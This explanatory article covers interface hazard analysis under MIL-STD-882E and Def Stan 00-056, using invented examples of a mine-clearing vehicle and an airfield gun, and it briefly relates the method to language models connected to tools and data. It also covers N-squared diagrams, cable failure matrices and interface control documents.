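# Interface hazard analysis in military system safety, and its application to language models connected to tools and data

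## What an interface hazard is and how military system safety rates risk

Interface hazard analysis concerns the places where one system meets another. It is part of system safety, the engineering discipline that armed forces and their suppliers use to find dangers in equipment and control them before anyone gets hurt.

A hypothetical but ordinary case shows why those places need their own analysis. A ground station drives an unmanned mine-clearing vehicle by radio. To save bandwidth, the station transmits only when the operator moves the control. The vehicle keeps carrying out its last command until a new one arrives. Both behaviours match the specifications, and both machines pass their acceptance tests. Then a soldier steps into the vehicle's path, the operator lets go of the control, and the station sends "stop" once. Radio interference blocks the message, so the vehicle keeps driving.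 Neither machine has broken, and testing each one alone would not have revealed a fault.

An interface is a place where two systems, parts, people or organisations pass energy, material, data or commands to each other. The radio link in the example is one, and the operator's hand on the control is another. Most of the other terms come from the US Department of Defense's standard *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap, which British texts call an "accident", is an unintended event or series of events that causes death, injury, illness, loss of property or environmental damage. In the example, the hazard is a vehicle moving under a command that the operator has withdrawn, and the mishap is the collision. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. Here the causal factors are the lost message, a station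 that never resends its messages, and a vehicle with no timer to stop it when the radio signal is lost. An interface hazard is a hazard with at least one causal factor in what passes, or fails to pass, across an interface.

A hazard is a condition rather than an object. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), an earlier edition of the standard, counts fuel in an undesired location as a hazard, but not the fuel itself. Messages work the same way. "Advance" is harmless while the lane ahead is empty but can be lethal ten seconds later, when the lane is occupied, so an engineer cannot sort messages into safe and dangerous ones without knowing what the receiver will be doing when each arrives.

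### Interfaces inside and outside the boundary

Some interfaces connect subsystems of the same system. If one company builds both the station and the vehicle, its chief engineer can require that the station repeat its commands and that the vehicle stop when the commands stop, and can release both changes together.

An external interface joins the system under analysis to something outside its boundary. Suppose the station belongs to another programme, has been in service for eight years and also controls three other vehicles. The vehicle's engineers can request changes to the station but cannot require them, and its owner has a different budget and release schedule. A repair on one side alone may not work. For example, if the station transmits only when a command changes, a timer that cuts the drive after half a second of silence would halt the vehicle in the middle of every steady run. Either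 both owners make a change or the vehicle's engineers design around the station as it is.

Software built around a language model, a program that generates text in response to text, has such connections too. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software executes. A retrieval source is a store of documents or records from which software fetches text for the model's input. A downstream application is software or a service that shows, stores or acts on the model's output. Data or commands cross each of these connections, often to or from something another company owns. Neither the US standard nor its British counterpart addresses this case, so treating these connections as interfaces in the military sense is an inference from the definitions.

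### From a hazard to a risk level

The Department of Defense divides system safety work into eight elements. A programme documents its safety approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, identifies measures that might mitigate it, puts the chosen measures in place, verifies that they work, obtains formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and then manages that risk for the rest of the system's life. Engineers may repeat parts of this sequence. Two requirements explicitly concern interfaces. Hazard identification must cover them, including those with people, and the programme office must consider any change to them after the system enters service. Contracts can add detailed analysis tasks to this minimum.

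In the standard, risk is a combination of how severe a mishap would be and how probable it is. Severity has four categories, and a mishap falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Environmental impact | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10M or more |
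| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1M to under $10M |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Moderate, reversible | $100K to under $1M |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal | Under $100K |

Probability levels run from A, for a mishap likely to happen often in the life of an item, to E, for one so unlikely that engineers can assume it may never happen. Level F is for hazards that the design has removed. The standard defines these levels in words, and an appendix gives example numbers as guidance only. Under the standard, representative data are preferable where a programme has them. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

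| Probability level | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Under 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
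| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The runaway vehicle can kill, so its severity is Catastrophic, category 1. Suppose the safety team estimates, from radio losses and how often people stand near the vehicle, one fatal collision for every 500 vehicle lifetimes. This probability, 2 × 10⁻³, falls in band C, so the code is 1C and the risk level is High. If both owners then make their changes and the team's estimate drops to one in 20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, the code becomes 1D and the level Serious. Reaching Medium would take a further fiftyfold reduction, and no estimate, however small, makes a potentially fatal hazard Low.

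The grid is coarse. Band D spans three orders of magnitude, so a one-in-1,100 chance of a death and a one-in-900,000 chance get the same rating. The choice of unit matters even more. The Department of Defense lets programmes count mishaps per item lifetime, per flight hour, per missile firing or per mile driven. One death in 500 vehicle lifetimes is a High risk. If the vehicle lasts 5,000 hours, the same risk is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in band E and is rated Medium. Programmes must document the numerical definitions they use, so a reviewer can at least see the choice.

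Interface hazards are difficult to rate by probability. Engineers can measure how often a radio drops a message, but a missing timer has no failure rate because it is always missing. The standard states that historical data cannot give the probability that a single software function will fail, so it grades software by severity and degree of control instead.

### Choosing a measure and keeping the record

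The standard ranks mitigations in an order of precedence, from most to least effective. The first choice is a design that eliminates the hazard. For example, if a cable and winch haul the vehicle, a lost radio message cannot keep it moving. If elimination isn't possible, engineers alter the design to lower severity or probability, perhaps by capping the vehicle's speed or having the station repeat every command. The third choice is an engineered feature or device, such as the half-second timer, which interrupts the sequence once it has begun. The fourth is a warning device, such as an alarm at the station that sounds when the vehicle fails to acknowledge "stop". Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the Department of Defense advises programmes to avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard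 to level F.

At an external interface, the measures this ranking prefers are less convenient because they tend to need cooperation from whoever is responsible for the neighbouring system. An instruction in the manual telling soldiers to keep fifty metres away can be added without that cooperation, so an analyst should expect weak measures like this to be used at external interfaces more often than they should be.

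Every hazard goes into a hazard tracking system, a record that follows it from discovery to closure and that both contractor and government can open. At a minimum it holds:

- the hazard, the associated mishap and the hazard's current status;
- the initial risk (the first assessment, which stays as a fixed baseline), the target risk that the programme manager plans to reach, and the risk for particular events such as a field test;
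- the mitigations that the team considered and those it selected;
- the verification that risk has fallen, and each formal acceptance of what remains.

The vehicle's initial risk would be 1C and its target risk 1D. Before the system exposes anyone to a known risk, the authority designated by defense policy must accept that risk. For Serious and High risks, a user representative must formally concur before the authority accepts them.

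The minimum list does not include the causal factor, which is what makes a hazard an interface hazard. A programme that keeps only the minimum can have a complete entry for "vehicle fails to stop" that never mentions the radio link, and anyone who later searches the record for hazards at that link will miss it. Task 101, an optional management task, adds fields for the causal factor, the subsystem and the system's mode of operation. Even this longer list has no field for the interface itself, so a programme that wants to search by interface has to add one.

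### The British approach

The UK counterpart is Defence Standard 00-056, whose current Part 1 is the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). It sets contract requirements for suppliers of products, services and systems, and does not change the ministry's own legal duties. It defines harm more narrowly than the US standard does, as death, physical or psychological injury, or damage to health. The loss of an empty $10M vehicle is therefore Catastrophic in the US table but matters under 00-056 only if it puts someone's life or health at risk.

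British policy also applies a different test, requiring risks to life to be both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). What a supplier has to show depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is broadly acceptable, and no person or group bears an unusually high share of it, following current codes and good practice can be enough. If the risk is tolerable only if ALARP, the Ministry of Defence expects good practice plus further reduction, until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An intolerable risk must be reduced whatever the cost. In the timer example, an American programme with a hazard at 1D can weigh cost, schedule and performance, then seek acceptance of a Serious risk. A British supplier that left out a cheap timer would struggle to defend the omission even if the risk were already tolerable, because the timer's cost could hardly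 count as grossly disproportionate to a life.

Only an accountable person, someone named as responsible for the risk to life, may decide that a risk is ALARP and tolerable, so the supplier does not make the final judgement. The accountable person relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. That environment includes other systems. The Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to define any known systems that will interface or interact with its own, "whether extant or planned", so an analyst may have to consider systems that have not been built yet.

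Issue 8 (October 2023) replaced Issue 7. The main change was replacing every "should" in the requirements with "shall", to remove commercial ambiguity about what a contractor had agreed to do.

### How the American standard reached its present form

System safety took shape in the US missile and space programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, in which many contractors built parts of one vehicle. The first MIL-STD-882 dates from July 1969. In the 1977 edition, MIL-STD-882A, the Department of Defense listed identifying "possible safety interface problems" among the tasks for a programme's opening phase, while engineers were still comparing concepts. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists further editions from the 1980s and 1990s.

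As part of a reform of government purchasing, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) moved the safety tasks out of the standard and into a separate reference collection. Government and industry asked for them back, and MIL-STD-882E restored them in May 2012. It also added a task, system-of-systems hazard analysis, for finding hazards that exist only because separate systems are connected.

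Change 1, of 27 September 2023, is a light amendment. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, it added civilian harm to the foreword, the definitions and the examples of requirements that a programme must identify. It replaced references to Department of Defense Instruction 5000.02, which had specified who may accept a risk, with references to the 5000 series as a whole. It also put the opening of the general requirements into contractually binding language. Hales lists no change to the severity categories, so the 2012 thresholds, including the $10M line for Catastrophic, appear to still stand. The same paragraph number can refer to different definitions in the two versions. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, civilian harm is now defined at 3.2.4, which covered commercial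 off-the-shelf items in 2012.

The action plan that prompted Change 1 is more relevant to interfaces than the wording of Change 1 itself. In a passage Hales quotes, the plan called for safety reviews to consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. Such an abort may depend on a command reaching the weapon in flight. If it does, a measure meant to protect civilians also adds an interface that can fail.

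A larger revision of MIL-STD-882E is possible. A joint working group looked for a civilian standard to replace it and found one serious candidate among 31, but rejected it, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and too little on hazard tracking. DeLuca and Vega (2024, *MIL-STD-882E*) reported that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the existing text by October 2024, and that edition F would follow if the Department's standardization council approved. A Department of the Air Force safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still cites edition E.

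## Putting interface analysis into the contract

If a contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming any tasks, the Department of Defense makes only Sections 3 (definitions) and 4 (general requirements) mandatory. This leaves out most of the standard's hundred or so pages, which describe tasks numbered from 101 for management, 201 for analysis, 301 for evaluation and 401 for verification. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, quotes the same rule from the text as amended by Change 1, so the amendment left it in place.

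The contract must specify each task separately, because no task description includes the requirements of another. Each description gives the task's purpose, the work the contractor must do, and a list of details for the government to fill in, some of which are compulsory. The task number and these details go into the request for proposals and the statement of work. Bidders may recommend adding or dropping tasks if they give reasons, so a bidder who notices that the buyer forgot a neighbouring system can raise it before anyone signs.

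### What Section 4 requires without any task

Paragraph 4.3.2 requires a systematic search for hazards that includes "system interfaces (to include human interfaces)". A contractor who never examined the mine-clearing vehicle's radio link would be in breach of this requirement.

It is also minimal. Section 3 does not define "interface", so buyer and supplier can disagree about whether the vehicle's engineers had to investigate the fact that the ground station transmits only when a command changes. Section 4 does not list the ways a message can go wrong or require a separate hazard analysis report. A single entry in the hazard tracking system reading "radio link fails, vehicle may not stop" would arguably be enough.

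Section 4 also addresses external interfaces in a passage on systems of systems, which are sets of interdependent systems connected to provide some capability. When older software becomes part of one, the passage advises engineers (the verb is "should") to reassess how much control that software has over hazards, looking at its functional and physical interfaces.

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes the related criticism that MIL-STD-882E as a whole offers a general method but does little to define specific risk-rated mitigation strategies. It proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. For interfaces, the optional tasks in MIL-STD-882E supply some of the missing detail.

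### What each task finds at an interface

Preliminary hazard analysis, Task 202, starts from a proposed design. The contractor considers 20 possible contributors to a mishap, including "interfaces and controls" and, where the system belongs to a network or a system of systems, "interface considerations to other systems". The contractor then gives each hazard an initial risk and identifies possible mitigations. For software, the analyst must set design criteria against faulty commands and responses, such as a command that is inadvertent, missing, untimely or of the wrong magnitude. These criteria go into the specifications. On the mine-clearing vehicle, an analyst asking about missing commands would identify the lost "stop" before the vehicle was built.

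Functional hazard analysis, Task 208, should also start as early as possible. The engineer lists the system's functions and asks what happens if each one disappears, degrades, malfunctions, or occurs at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The engineer also describes what each interface connects and what passes in and out, and asks the same questions about it. Each failure should be traced to its next effect and its final outcome. For example, if "stop on command" loses its radio input, the drive keeps running and the vehicle hits someone. The engineer then assigns each function to hardware, software or a human control, and grades the software functions. But Task 208 covers an individual system or its subsystems, so an analysis of the vehicle can treat the station as a source of inputs without examining how it produces them.

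Task 203, requirements analysis, mostly works from hazards that are already known. The contractor turns them, along with applicable laws and standards, into design requirements and decides how to verify each one. Approved requirements go into the design documents, including interface requirements specifications. The task should produce requirements such as "The vehicle shall stop after half a second without a valid message." The government must tailor the task to the contractor's relationship with whoever is responsible for the design. At an external interface, that relationship may not exist. The vehicle's builder can write the half-second timer into its own specification but cannot make the station send the regular messages that the timer needs.

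In subsystem hazard analysis (Task 204), the analyst examines one subsystem for component failures, human errors, timing errors and single faults that disable a whole function. The analysis includes purchased parts and treats a person as a component who receives inputs and produces outputs. It covers only interfaces between parts of the same subsystem, such as the vehicle's receiver and its decoder.

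System hazard analysis, Task 205, examines how the subsystems work together. Suppose one power supply feeds both the receiver and the emergency brake. A voltage drop would then cut off incoming commands and disable the brake at the same time. Neither failure looks fatal when the subsystems are analyzed separately, because the brake is the backup for a lost signal, and the operator can still control the vehicle if only the brake fails. Task 205 would uncover this hazard because it requires the contractor to look for common causes, simultaneous failures and failures of safety devices.

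Task 209, system-of-systems hazard analysis, covers hazards that would not exist if the systems were separate. For example, the vehicle might report the centre line of each lane it clears, while another programme's map display treats the reported points as the lane's left edge. In a three-metre lane, every truck that follows the map would be a metre and a half off centre. A truck that belongs to neither programme could then hit a mine, even though the vehicle cleared the lane and the map drew exactly the points it received. Under Task 209 the contractor must trace each such hazard to a place in the architecture, an interface, the data involved and the stakeholders. It must also assess the risk, recommend mitigations and verify that they work.

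| Task | Inside one subsystem | Between subsystems | With people | With off-the-shelf or government-furnished items | With a separately owned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 Preliminary | In outline | In outline | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a network or system of systems |
| 203 Requirements | Requirements for known hazards | Requirements for known hazards | Requirements for known hazards | Requirements for known hazards | Requirements on the contractor's side |
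| 204 Subsystem | Yes | No | Within the subsystem | Within the subsystem | Not named |
| 205 System | Not the focus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| 208 Functional | Yes | Yes | Yes, for human controls | Not named | Not named |
| 209 System of systems | Not the focus | Not the focus | Yes | Not named | Yes |

The tasks also differ in the paperwork they produce and in whether the contractor has to return to them.

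| Task | Main inputs | Where results go | Timing | Update after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | Mishap data and lessons from similar and older systems | Hazard tracking system | On the proposed design | No duty in the task |
| 203 | Laws, standards, specifications, known hazards | Specifications, test plans, manuals | All phases, with checks at design reviews | As the design evolves |
| 204 | Specifications, and the output of any separate software development | Report | No date set | Yes |
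| 205 | System specifications, and the output of any separate software development | Report | No date set | Yes |
| 208 | Mishap data and lessons from similar systems | Documented results | As early as possible | Yes, including operational changes |
| 209 | The government's list of systems in the architecture | Documented results | No date set | No duty in the task |

Tasks that produce a report or documented results require similar contents: a description of the system, the methods and assumptions, and the hazards found. The buyer has to set most of the delivery dates. Task 204 requires a subsystem design and Task 205 requires information about how the subsystems fit together, so a buyer would reasonably ask for drafts before the design reviews, while changes still cost little.

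The last column shows that neither Task 202 nor Task 209, the two tasks that name other systems, requires the contractor to update the analysis when something changes. This is awkward because a separately owned neighbouring system is the part most likely to change without the contractor hearing about it. Section 4 does require the programme office to consider interface changes once the system is in service, and Task 304 covers the review of engineering changes, but Task 304, like the other tasks, applies only if the contract names it.

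### Where system hazard analysis stops

Programmes that want a thorough analysis of their own product may well choose Tasks 204 and 205, because together they cover every subsystem and then the whole system. However, it is unclear what the whole system includes.

Task 205 covers interfaces with commercial products and government-furnished equipment as well as the contractor's own designs. Government-furnished equipment is property that the government holds or buys and then provides to the contractor. If the Army gives the vehicle's builder a military radio to install, the task covers the interface between the radio and the vehicle. When another company develops software for use within the system, the contractor must follow each phase of that work and tell the programme manager about any hazard that the developer needs to act on. The programme manager can then ask for the developer to be given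 direction.

The ground station is harder to classify because it belongs to another programme and nobody delivers it to the vehicle's builder as part of the vehicle. A contractor can reasonably say that it lies outside the integrated system, and Task 205 has no phrase about other systems like the one in Task 202.

If the contract required only Tasks 204 and 205, a careful analyst might still notice that the vehicle keeps driving when its radio input stops, but would have no specific duty to find out how the station behaves. The obvious fix is the half-second timer, but this station's silences between commands would keep triggering it. The contractor could deliver both reports in full, add the timer, and learn about the station only on the test range, where there would be pressure to disable the timer.

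The map hazard is even easier to miss because the harm happens to someone else's truck. Even Task 202 covers contributions to "subsystem or system mishaps", which an analyst could read as only mishaps to the vehicle and the people near it.

The general duty in paragraph 4.3.2 still applies alongside the purchased tasks, so the contractor must consider external interfaces but has not committed to any particular depth of analysis. Task 301, the safety assessment report, can hide this problem. The report must include recommendations for hazards "at the interface of the system with other systems", so a programme can buy a document with a section on external interfaces without having bought the analysis needed to support it.

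A buyer could close part of the gap by listing the station in the contract as government-furnished equipment and making it available to the contractor, which would bring its interface with the vehicle under Task 205. This suits one station and one vehicle, but works less well when the station serves four vehicles, because the contractor would be analysing as part of its own system something that three other programmes also depend on. The definition of government-furnished equipment is also loose, so it is unclear whether a station that the Army lends for a fortnight of testing would count.

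### Whether to buy Task 209

The main argument for Task 209 is that no other analysis task has hazards between systems as its main subject. Unlike Section 4, it also produces a record that ties each hazard to an interface and to the people with a stake in it. The need for this analysis is growing. According to George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide*, the Pentagon expects systems of systems to dominate future missions in peace and war, and in 2025 it joined with the university and the Systems Engineering Research Center to revise its guide to them.

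One argument against buying the task is that it asks a contractor to analyse systems that it did not design, cannot change and may have no right to inspect. For Tasks 202, 204 and 205, the government's list of details includes technical data on off-the-shelf and government-furnished items, but the list for Task 209 includes no equivalent data on the neighbouring systems. Without those data the contractor will have to guess, and a guess in a formal report is arguably worse than an acknowledged blank. The work may also be duplicated if six programmes share a network and each buys the task, because six contractors may then analyse the same 15 pairs of systems, each with a partial view. A government office or a single integrating contractor would often be better placed to do the analysis once.

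Task 209 is also very short. Task 205 lists things for the analyst to consider, such as timing errors, degraded performance and inadvertent functioning, and then lists relationships to review. It also requires the programme manager to approve the technique if the contract does not direct one. Task 209 has no such lists or approval requirement, and essentially requires the contractor to find the hazards, trace them, assess them, check the mitigations and write up the results. This leaves a diligent contractor free to choose a suitable method, but it also allows a contractor to comply while doing very little.

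On balance the task is worth buying where a neighbour can command the system, or where either side supplies information on which lives depend. If the neighbour only receives maintenance logs, the external-interface item in Task 202 is probably enough. Either way the buyer should add to the text, which the Department of Defense allows, since it describes its lists of details as not necessarily complete. For the vehicle, a useful contract would include:

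- the systems in the architecture, which Task 209 requires the government to identify: here the station, the map display and the other three vehicles;
- the concept of operations and the likely distances between systems, both of which are on the list for Task 209;
- the station's message specification and a named engineer who can answer questions about it, which are not;
- a duty to repeat the analysis when either side changes its software, also an addition;
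- the kinds of error to look for, which the buyer could copy from Tasks 202 and 205.

Task 102, the system safety program plan, is a sensible addition to the contract. If the contract covers a system of systems, the plan must describe how the contractor will analyse the interfaces between its partners' products and the finished system, and the contractor must use the data or analyses those partners provide.

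### The revision towards MIL-STD-882F

The next edition could fix some of these weaknesses, but it has been slow to arrive. Hales reported that the joint working group's technical team began looking for gaps in edition E on 31 May 2023 and expected to rank its findings within two or three months. More than a year later, in October 2024, DeLuca and Vega described six meetings, scheduled from August to October, to review the resulting list of 62 gaps. The team had given each gap a priority and a broad corrective action. With the standardization council's approval, the Air Force would prepare edition F in increments, followed by edition G.

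DeLuca and Vega give the number of gaps but not their subjects, so interfaces and AI may or may not be among them. Their chart of the working group includes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which makes AI a plausible topic. As another faint hint, Hales records that the group heard a briefing in April 2023 on IEC 63187-1, an international document on system safety for complex systems and defence. Neither fact shows that a change to Task 209 is coming.

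Edition E appears to be still in force, though it is unclear how far the revision has progressed by late 2026. GlobalSpec lists Change 1 as active and most current. According to an undated page from USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, the working group is still updating the standard.

A new edition of the standard would not necessarily help programmes already under way. The Department of Defense advises buyers to cite the standard's title, number and date, and a contract that cites the 2012 text or its 2023 amendment would normally keep that version until the parties agree to change it. A programme signing a contract now therefore has to write its own requirements for external interfaces.

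## Listing the interfaces with control documents and N-squared diagrams

Analysts first need a list of interfaces, whichever tasks a contract names, because they will probably not examine an unlisted connection. Two kinds of document help them build the list. An N-squared diagram is a square grid that shows which system elements pass something to which others. An interface control document (ICD) is the agreed record of what crosses an interface, in what form and under what limits.

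In an invented example, an army buys a gun to defend an airfield against hostile aircraft. The system has four elements: a radar that tracks aircraft, a fire-control computer that works out where to aim, the gun itself, and a console where an operator decides whether to engage. Friendly aircraft use the same airfield, so the system relies on two outside elements to avoid shooting them down: the airfield's data feed of friendly positions and the identification transponder in each friendly aircraft. The transponder is a radio that sends a coded reply when the radar transmits a coded question.

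### Building and reading the grid

To build the diagram, an engineer writes the elements along the diagonal of a grid and compares each one with every other. An element's outputs go in its row and its inputs in its column. For example, the cell in the radar's row and the computer's column holds what the radar sends to the computer, and the cell in the computer's row and the radar's column holds what the computer sends back. Each of n elements can send something to n − 1 others, so the grid has n(n − 1) cells besides the diagonal, or 30 for six elements.

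| Into radar | Into computer | Into gun | Into console | Into feed | Into transponder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Aircraft tracks and coded replies | – | – | – | Coded question |
| Sector to search | COMPUTER | Aiming angles, fire command | Air picture | Receipts for position messages | – |
| – | Barrel angles, gun status | GUN | – | – | – |
| – | Engage, hold fire | – | CONSOLE | – | – |
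| – | Friendly positions | – | – | FEED | – |
| Coded reply | – | – | – | Identity and position | TRANSPONDER |

Eleven cells have an entry, each marking a connection. Six connections are internal to the system, four cross its boundary, and one is entirely outside it. The computer sends or receives in eight of the eleven, so an analyst with little time should start with those eight.

The gun's builder could easily leave out the connection from the transponder to the feed, since neither end belongs to the gun system. But that connection shows that the airfield gets some of its friendly positions from the transponders. If a transponder fails, the aircraft may disappear from the feed and also stop answering the radar. A single fault can therefore remove both protections, even though they look independent when only the gun system is considered.

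Robert Lano invented the N-squared diagram in the 1970s at TRW, an American aerospace company. Lano's booklet *The N2 Chart* circulated inside the company from 1977, followed by the book *A technique for software and systems design* (1979). Engineers first used the grid for data passing between pieces of software. According to *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control* (Lalli, Kastner and Hartt, 1997), some NASA centres were also applying it to hardware by the 1990s. The manual's sample grid covers twelve pieces of orbital equipment and marks each connection as electrical, mechanical or a supplied service, but doesn't show its direction. That is convenient for a first pass, but a hazard analyst also needs the direction, because losing a "hold fire" on its way to the computer is a different problem from losing a status report on its way back.

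In its systems engineering handbook, NASA now asks projects to set procedures for controlling internal and external interfaces, "including human" ones. An N-squared diagram provides a list of the interfaces to control.

### Checking the empty cells

The other 19 cells are empty because nobody intended a connection, but something may cross anyway. In the 1970s the US Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Organization (SAMSO) had contractors record, for each major component, the outside conditions that could make it fail. The examples in SAMSO's *Methodology for System Safety Analysis* include reversed, high or low power, temperature, shock, vibration, radio interference, electrical transients and chemical effects. An analyst can go through the same list for every empty cell. For the airfield gun, the results might look like this:

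| Empty cells | What might cross, or what is missing |
|---|---|
| Gun to radar | Recoil shakes the antenna and spoils its tracks |
| Gun to console | Noise from firing drowns an alarm or a spoken order |
| Radar to gun; feed to gun | Radio energy induces a current in the gun's firing circuit |
| Radar to feed; gun to feed | Interference blocks the airfield's data radio |
| Feed to radar; feed to transponder | Airfield transmitters drown the coded question or reply |
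| Radar to console | Interference corrupts the display |
| Console to radar | An electrical fault trips a circuit breaker that both share |
| Console to gun | Nothing crosses, so "hold fire" depends on the computer |
| Feed to console; console to feed | Airfield staff and the operator telephone each other |
| Gun to transponder | A shell |
| Computer to transponder; console to transponder; transponder to computer, gun or console | Nothing credible at these distances and power levels |

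The analyst should record the reason for each "nothing credible", since a later change, such as a stronger transmitter, could make it wrong.

The link from gun to radar is probably the most worrying of the unintended ones. If recoil tilts the antenna by half a degree, an aircraft two kilometres away appears about 17 metres from its true position. The error occurs only while the gun is firing, so a radar test with the gun silent would not reveal it.

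The empty cell from console to gun raises the opposite concern, that the designers left out a useful link. If the computer freezes while the gun is firing, the operator has no other way to stop the gun. A hard-wired cut-off switch would fill the cell.

The shell in the gun-to-transponder cell is the friendly-fire mishap. It looks odd there because the grid includes the transponder but not the aircraft carrying it. Shared power is a more practical example of how the choice of elements limits what the grid can show. Suppose one generator supplies the radar, computer, gun and console. When the gun's motors start, they draw a surge of current and the radar's voltage drops. Adding the generator as a seventh element expands the grid from 30 cells to 42 and lets the analyst trace the disturbance from gun to generator to radar.

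Unintended links can also share a cell with intended ones. The gun sends barrel angles to the computer, but it may also shake the computer's circuit boards. A thorough check therefore covers all 30 cells.

### The cable failure matrix

SAMSO applied a similar method to the inside of a cable. Its standard, which replaced a May 1974 edition, required a cable failure matrix for each cable assembly in the equipment a contractor was developing. The matrix took the place of a full fault analysis, since engineers already knew what cables do and how they fail.

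The analyst first lists the wires in a table. For each wire, the table gives its function (one SAMSO example is a signal that ignites ordnance), the pins at both ends, the wire's size and shielding, and the worst-case voltage and current. The electrical values come from the latest interface control drawings. SAMSO showed a modified drawing that included the list of wire runs, so the analyst could see what each wire carried and where it went.

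Next, the analyst draws a grid for each connector, with the pins on both axes and an extra column for the connector's case, and marks every pair of pins that could touch if one of them bent. Geometry rules out many pairs. SAMSO treated pins of 8 gauge or larger as too thick to bend that far, although a thinner neighbour could still bend and touch one. A short circuit has no direction, so half the grid is enough. SAMSO's simplest example, a seven-wire cable with a seven-pin connector at each end, gives 21 pairs of pins to consider, plus seven possible shorts to the case. For the bundle of wires between the connectors, the analyst assumes that any wire can short to any other unless the two never run together, and also considers broken wires and shorts to the shielding.

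Suppose the airfield gun's cable from the computer carries the fire command on one pin and a steady 24-volt supply on the next, and the gun fires whenever 24 volts reaches the command pin. A bent pin could then fire the gun with no command from the computer. The N-squared diagram doesn't show the neighbouring pin, because the cell for that cable contains only the words "fire command". Moving the supply to the far side of the connector would remove the bent-pin hazard, but the two wires could still short inside the bundle unless they ran in separate cables.

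SAMSO did not require connector grids for shorts caused by loose foreign material, such as a metal shaving. Each matrix also covered only one contractor's equipment. When a failure looked minor in that equipment but might be dangerous in the whole system, the contractor added a "marginal flag" to its wider fault analysis to alert the company responsible for integrating the safety work.

### What an interface control document contains

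An N-squared cell has room for a few words, such as "friendly positions". The ICD gives the detail that engineers need to build both sides. For the connection from the feed to the computer, it might include:

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Signal | A position message for each friendly aircraft |
| Format | Identity, latitude, longitude, altitude and time of measurement, with the order and bit length of each |
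| Units | Degrees, metres and seconds |
| Rate | One message per aircraft per second |
| Latency | At most two seconds from measurement to arrival |
| Electrical limits | Signal voltages, shielding, grounding and surge protection |
| Mechanical limits | Connector type, cable length and space for a technician to reach the plug |
| Behaviour on fault | A "feed degraded" message within one second if the airfield loses its source |

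An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 400 metres in two seconds. The computer's designers need to know the two-second latency limit to decide whether a position from the feed and a track from the radar belong to the same aircraft.

Real entries can be just as specific. Lalli and colleagues reproduce one for a satellite on a Titan IV rocket, which covers a signal that arms a safety relay for the satellite's main engines. The rocket must send the signal 10 seconds after the second engine cutoff and a backup at 17 seconds, each accurate to half a second. Another entry covers cooling water for a submarine's navigation gyroscopes. It requires an inlet temperature of 48 to 54 °F, a steady flow of 2 gallons a minute (±10%) to each unit, and a remote alarm if the flow drops.

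Engineers should be able to tell from the ICD alone whether the two sides are compatible, even when every dimension or voltage is at its worst permitted value. However, Lalli and colleagues found that the information needed to control an interface rarely made up more than half of an ICD. The rest costs money to maintain and can confuse whoever is designing the other side.

Early in a project, some values do not exist yet. Lalli and colleagues call such a gap a void, and recommend giving it an identifying number, a supplier, a due date and, where possible, interim limits. In their example, a guidance system's designers had not settled the minimum height of an electrical pulse, so both sides worked to 9 volts, plus or minus 2. The final figure was due 45 days after the guidance system's preliminary design review. An ICD should have about 80% of its detail by the preliminary review and 99% near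 the critical design review, where engineers present the detailed design. A safety analyst who reads it at the preliminary review should expect gaps, and can ask whether each hazard stays controlled across the whole interim range.

A void that could significantly affect safety gets a bracket on the engineering drawings. The bracket stays until someone has supplied the missing information or a correction, assessed the risk, planned how to verify the interface and changed the ICD, and the right people have signed.

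### Signing and changing the document

The owners of both sides sign the ICD. Under the NASA procedure, the contractors give technical approval first and the project authority follows. Once signed, the ICD is a baseline, the only official definition of the interface, and neither side may change it without the other's agreement. For the friendly-position feed, the gun's programme office and the airfield authority would both have to sign.

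Lalli and colleagues advise appointing an independent custodian for the interface control document. They argue that designers dislike freezing their designs and so tend to disclose as little as they can. A custodian with no stake in either side can read the document the way an engineer would if they had to build the matching half.

An interface control working group deals with disagreements. *Interface Control Working Group (ICWG)*, an appendix to a US Federal Aviation Administration standard, requires at least one member from every participating contractor and government agency. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A* limits the group to problems that engineers cannot settle by talking directly, and makes the government the arbitrator if the group fails to settle them.

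A change usually goes through these steps:

1. Someone on either side sends the custodian a request with the reason for the change and the effect of refusing it.
2. The custodian checks the technical effect and issues a proposed notice with the old and new wording.
3. The affected organisations comment, within 30 working days in NASA's suggested timetable.
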